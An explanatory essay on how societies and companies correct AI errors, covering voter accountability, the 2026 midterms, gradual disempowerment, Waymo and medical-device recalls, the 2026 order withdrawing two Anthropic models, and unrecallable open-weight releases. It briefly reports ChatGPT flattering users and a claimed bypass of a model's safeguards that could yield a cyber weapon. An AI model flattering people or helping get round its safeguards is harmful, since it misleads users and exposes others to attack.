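Later work disputes that voters are short-sighted. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, argue that a disaster reveals how well a government had prepared, so a sensible voter can change their mind about the government after an event it did not cause. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty show that politicians may neglect prevention even if voters are fully rational. Voters often can't tell whether a precaution was necessary or just a favour to a contractor, but they can see that a flooded town needs help. If the problem is missing information, published audit results and incident counts could let voters recognise useful prevention, so this explanation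 leaves more room for improvement than Healy and Malhotra's.

Voters' gratitude also fades. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the German government's response to the 2002 floods. The response raised the governing party's vote share in affected areas by about 7 percentage points that year. About a quarter of the gain remained in the 2005 election, and none was left by 2009. If an AI company or ministry made an error just after an election, voters might similarly have forgotten it by the next one.

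### The American midterms of November 2026

AI was a prominent issue in the US midterm elections, mostly because of the data centres that run it. Both sides of the argument over regulation had raised money. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes separate AI rules in each state, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups could raise and spend much more by November.

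The industry lost heavily in the midterms despite its spending. Voters rejected candidates it had backed, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in the Free Press Journal, gives the same combined figure, 56%, but for "AI and data centers". Democrats won control of Congress and the governorships of Texas and Georgia, where their candidates had campaigned partly on pausing data centre construction.

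It is unclear how much of this was about AI. Voters worried more about the cost of living, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But President Trump supported the centres, so some people may have turned against them because they disliked him.

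The survey also asked people to explain their opposition. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and electricity or water bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Officials can't tell from these results whether people want better audits or faster incident reports.

Some corrections came before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development. As opinion turned, the approaching election, which he went on to lose, led him to announce that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. Public Citizen, a campaign group, then found that the state was still issuing some, which led officials to shut down the automatic system responsible.

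The new Congress could also help with errors inside AI companies. Pat Ryan had promised hearings if Democrats won the House. OpenAI could decline to answer a letter from two members of the minority, but a committee controlled by the majority can subpoena documents and testimony. The earliest this can happen is January 2027, about eight months after OpenAI's agents began writing on the wiki. Legislation will be harder because President Trump can veto it.

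### Why a vote cannot single out one error

An election gives voters very few ways to express what they want. If a government has 20 yes-or-no decisions to make, there are more than a million possible combinations, and in a two-party system voters choose between two of them. Someone who cares deeply about wrongful refusals by AI systems may still vote for a party that ignores the problem because they prefer its tax policy.

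When one vote settles several issues, the winner can even be a party that most voters disagree with on every issue. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 as the Ostrogorski paradox, after an earlier critic of political parties. In the table, each row is a fifth of the electorate. Party X would make AI developers compensate people their systems harm, and party Y would not. Everyone votes for the party they prefer on most issues.

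| Share of voters | Economy | Housing | AI repayment | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 20% | X | X | X | X |
| 20% | X | X | X | X |

On each of the three issues, 60% of voters prefer X, but Y wins the election with 60% of the vote. The new government could honestly believe that the public had rejected repayment.

Local ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide one question at a time. In November 2026 voters decided 41 measures on restricting data centres and sided with the industry on only one, according to The Free Press Journal, though counts differ between trackers. Those votes gave local officials a clearer instruction than the results for Congress could. They also show that voters will support a precaution when the harms it prevents are familiar, such as noise or higher bills. But someone has to know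 about an error before it can go on a ballot. Nobody could have proposed a measure on how a refund model counts 30 days, and the model would have been wrong for months before the vote.

Elections work better as a threat that makes other feedback channels effective. A minister who fears losing office has a reason to read the Ombudsman's report if journalists will tell voters about it. The threat is weaker when the error harms a small or unpopular group. The 43,753 parents recognised as victims are about 0.3% of Dutch voters, and for years most politicians believed that many such parents were cheating.

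### If states come to depend less on people

The threat also depends on governments needing something from their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this need even if no system rebels and no government abolishes elections. They distinguish people's explicit influence on institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from their implicit influence. States, firms and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers willing to obey, and if enough of them refuse, its policies fail regardless of the law.

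AI could gradually remove this second kind of influence. Individual and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, a growing share would have to come from the companies that owned it, giving ministers more reason to listen to those companies. Software could process benefit claims without officials who might object, as some Dutch civil servants did. Citizens would still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and public opinion, and fear that people could permanently lose their influence.

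People might keep their political influence even if AI did most of the work, because they could still vote. Pensioners do little taxable work, yet politicians court them because they turn out to vote. This is only partly reassuring, since pensioners live in states that still need other people's work. Many AI alignment researchers also argue that people could use AI systems that faithfully served them to spot a loss of influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition could still push firms and states to hand over decisions to AI, even if each system did what its owner wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that human work will disappear. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would leave states dependent on the people who do them.

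States funded by oil are the nearest existing test, since they also have little need to tax their people's work. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway already had strong courts, a free press and competitive elections when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it kept those institutions. Countries that found oil before they had these have more often remained autocracies. If AI revenue works in a similar way, the rules countries adopt while they still depend on workers will matter more than any they try to adopt later.

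## Can an error be undone once it is found?

Public pressure can make a company or ministry want to correct an error, but how much it can correct depends on where the system runs and what the system has already done. A developer can replace a model on its own computers within a day, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Fixing the software also does not return a home that a family lost over a false debt.

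### Rolling back a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer keeps copies of earlier versions. To roll back, engineers load one onto the servers and redirect customers' requests to it, usually a few servers at a time so that the service keeps running. Customers don't have to install anything. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

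A rollback works only if the old version does not have the fault. The three faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in the software that runs the models, so restoring an older model would not have removed them. A rollback also leaves in place anything the faulty version wrote. If the refund agent had noted in a customer's file that the return period was over, the restored version could read the note and refuse the refund again.

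Some developers let customers stay on a version of their choice. This protects customers from a bad update, but those who have chosen a faulty version will still have the error until they switch.

### One recall of self-driving cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It owns the cars and updates their software remotely, so its recalls don't require garage visits or letters to owners. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still receives a report on every recall, and since 2021 it has required operators of automated cars to report crashes.

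In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces one fault to an August 2025 change in how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars were already designed to avoid holding up buses. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

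| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case of a car passing a school bus because of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The repair reaches all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
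| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

NHTSA learned of the problem from a single media report, about a Waymo car in Atlanta that drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other cases. Crash reports could not have revealed them, because no car had hit anyone.

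Waymo decided how to fix its cars' illegal passing of school buses 38 days after the first known case, and finished installing the repair 18 days later. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, and Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations resulting from the fault. It could probably have ended the problem sooner by restoring the software it used before August, since the fault appeared only with the new release. It also declined a request from Texas to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

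Waymo filed the recall 23 days after the last car received the new software. The filing still put on record what the repair was supposed to do, so the regulator could check whether it did.

The repair did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles. The software had done what Waymo wanted, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

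On 9 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo's repair, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Restricting the cars before repairing them

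Waymo has been much quicker to keep its cars away from a danger than to make them handle it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one failed to stop fully at a flooded road. All of them had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April 2026, though NHTSA (2026) noted that the full remedy was still in development. The limits were not tight enough, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

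Driving into closed freeway lanes has been a harder error to correct. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that new software reached the fleet between 16 and 29 June and that freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

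The fault came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo from its freeways until the company could show that its corrections worked (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. It filed another recall, of 4,488 cars, on 19 November, while it was still working on the remedy.

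As a rule of thumb, an overseer should wait about three times the usual gap between incidents before believing that a repair has worked. Waymo's eight incidents in 37 days came to one every four or five days. If a repair had changed nothing, there would be less than a 5% chance of going 14 days without an incident, so two weeks without one would be good evidence that the repair had worked. For a fault that appears twice a year, the wait would be 18 months. The rule assumes that incidents are independent. Waymo's were not, because several cars met the same closure on the same day, so two weeks without an incident might only mean that there were no roadworks.

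### AI medical devices

Repairs take longer to spread when the manufacturer does not own the machines. In the US, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that reads scans. When a device is faulty, the manufacturer usually starts the recall, though the FDA can order one. Hospitals then have to install the correction or stop using the device.

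*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error.

The 43% probably overstates how early faults appear, because the FDA had authorised many of the devices too recently for a late recall. The figure is still worrying. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are similar to an existing device, usually without a trial on patients, so some of these early recalls may have corrected errors that a trial would have caught. The recall dates also show when manufacturers acted, which could be long after the first patient received a wrong result.

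### A government order to withdraw a model

Waymo and the device makers mostly started their own recalls, but a government can also force a developer to withdraw a model it wants to keep selling. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

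The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Rozenshtein thinks it relied on an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the claim that giving someone access to a model is an export is novel. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under these controls, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

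David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could use another public model.

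It took hours to withdraw the models and 19 days to start restoring them. After two weeks, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Yet shortly before the letter to Anthropic, the White House issued an order ruling out mandatory licences, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

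The European Commission has had a more formal power of this kind since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate the model first and discuss remedies with the developer. These steps protect developers better than the American procedure did against an order based on a disputed test result, but they would be too slow for a danger that grows by the hour.

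### What withdrawal costs

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order did not affect its other models, so customers could switch to those. A suspension costs customers much more when they have no substitute. Suppose a regulator had responded to the refund error by ordering the model off, and staff had to handle every request by hand. At 50 requests a day per shop, six minutes per request and $25 an hour, that would cost each shop $125 a day, or $500,000 a day across all 4,000 shops. The wrong refusals cost customers $160,000 a day, so withdrawing the model would cost about three times as much as the error. A rollback would lose only the update's improvements.

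A withdrawal can also hinder the repair. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that keeping such staff away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

Customers who were never cut off may also change their plans. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected customers abroad to find it harder to commit to American AI if they believed Washington could switch it off. A hospital or bank can protect itself by keeping a second supplier or enough trained staff to manage without AI, but it has to pay for them every year and may never need them.

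### Models that nobody can recall

The June order took effect within hours because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its download page and publish a better version, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have.

In April 2024, a Microsoft team published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2 and soon took it down, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft could not undo the release, because people had already downloaded the model and they posted copies elsewhere.

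Honest users may install a repaired version, but at their own pace. Suppose the 4,000 shops ran downloaded copies of the refund model, and each week a tenth of those still using the faulty copy replaced it. The remaining faulty copies would wrongly refuse about 280,000 customers after the developer published the repair, more than four times as many as were wrongly refused before the engineer heard of the error. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software has no reason to install a safer one.

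A government order would not help much either. The Commission could ask a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, and large hosting sites would probably remove it. The order would help most in the first hours after release, when few people have a copy, but regulators rarely know of a fault by then.

### Repairing decisions one by one

Even a perfect rollback changes only what a system does next. Somebody then has to find each person the error harmed, work out what they are owed and get it to them. Robodebt's victims waited for a court case and a group lawsuit before the Australian government settled with them.

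The cost of this work depends heavily on what the system recorded. In the 16 days before the engineer heard of the refund error, the shops refused about 384,000 requests, one in six of them wrongly. If the records include delivery dates, a short program can list all 64,000 customers who were wrongly refused. If staff have to look up each refusal by hand, at five minutes each, that takes 32,000 hours and costs about $800,000. Paying everyone without checking would be quickest, but it would cost $15.4 million, of which the shops owe only $2.6 million. A government that had wrongly stopped people's benefits might still reasonably choose to pay everyone.

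Repaying money is easier than getting it back. A shop that wrongly refused a $40 refund can still pay it, but a company whose agent paid a false invoice needs the bank to act before the recipient moves the money. Other errors cannot be undone, such as when an agent emails a private file to a stranger or an AI scan reader misses a cancer for a year.

### Errors that can wait and errors that cannot

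Errors can be roughly divided by whether they can be corrected before the harm becomes permanent. If they can, correcting them after the fact is safe.

| Error | Who can stop it, and how fast | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund from a hosted model | The developer, in hours or days | Correct afterwards, and keep records for repayment |
| Robotaxis mishandling a kind of road | The operator or a regulator, in about a day by restricting them; weeks to repair | Restrict at the first incident, and lift the restriction after testing |
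| Wrong result from a medical device | The manufacturer and then each hospital, in weeks or longer | Test on patients first, then monitor closely |
| Wrongly stopped benefit | The agency, if it admits the error; in some cases years | Require notice and a chance to appeal before payment stops |
| Deleted database or released secret | Nobody, once it has happened | Limit what the agent can do |
| Dangerous ability in an open-weight model | Nobody, once people have copies | Decide before release |

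The robotaxis fall between the two approaches because most of their errors are near misses. If one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, the chance of an injury in 12 passes would be 1.2%, and an operator that acted on the early passes would probably be in time to prevent one. If one in ten passes injured a child, the chance would be 72%. Correction therefore works much better for faults that cause many harmless errors before a serious one than for equally common faults that do their worst damage the first time.

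A benefits office can make its errors easier to undo by waiting before it acts on a software flag. If the office keeps paying a flagged claim for eight weeks while the claimant replies, a mistaken flag takes up some staff time. If it stops the payment the same day, the claimant may miss the rent. Waiting costs money whenever the software was right, but the office can estimate that cost in advance, and it is usually smaller than the cost of reopening thousands of old cases.

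A developer can switch off a hosted model with dangerous abilities in hours, but an attacker may need only one successful session to get working attack software from it. Switching off the model does not delete that software from the attacker's computer, so the safeguards for these abilities have to work before the model goes on sale.
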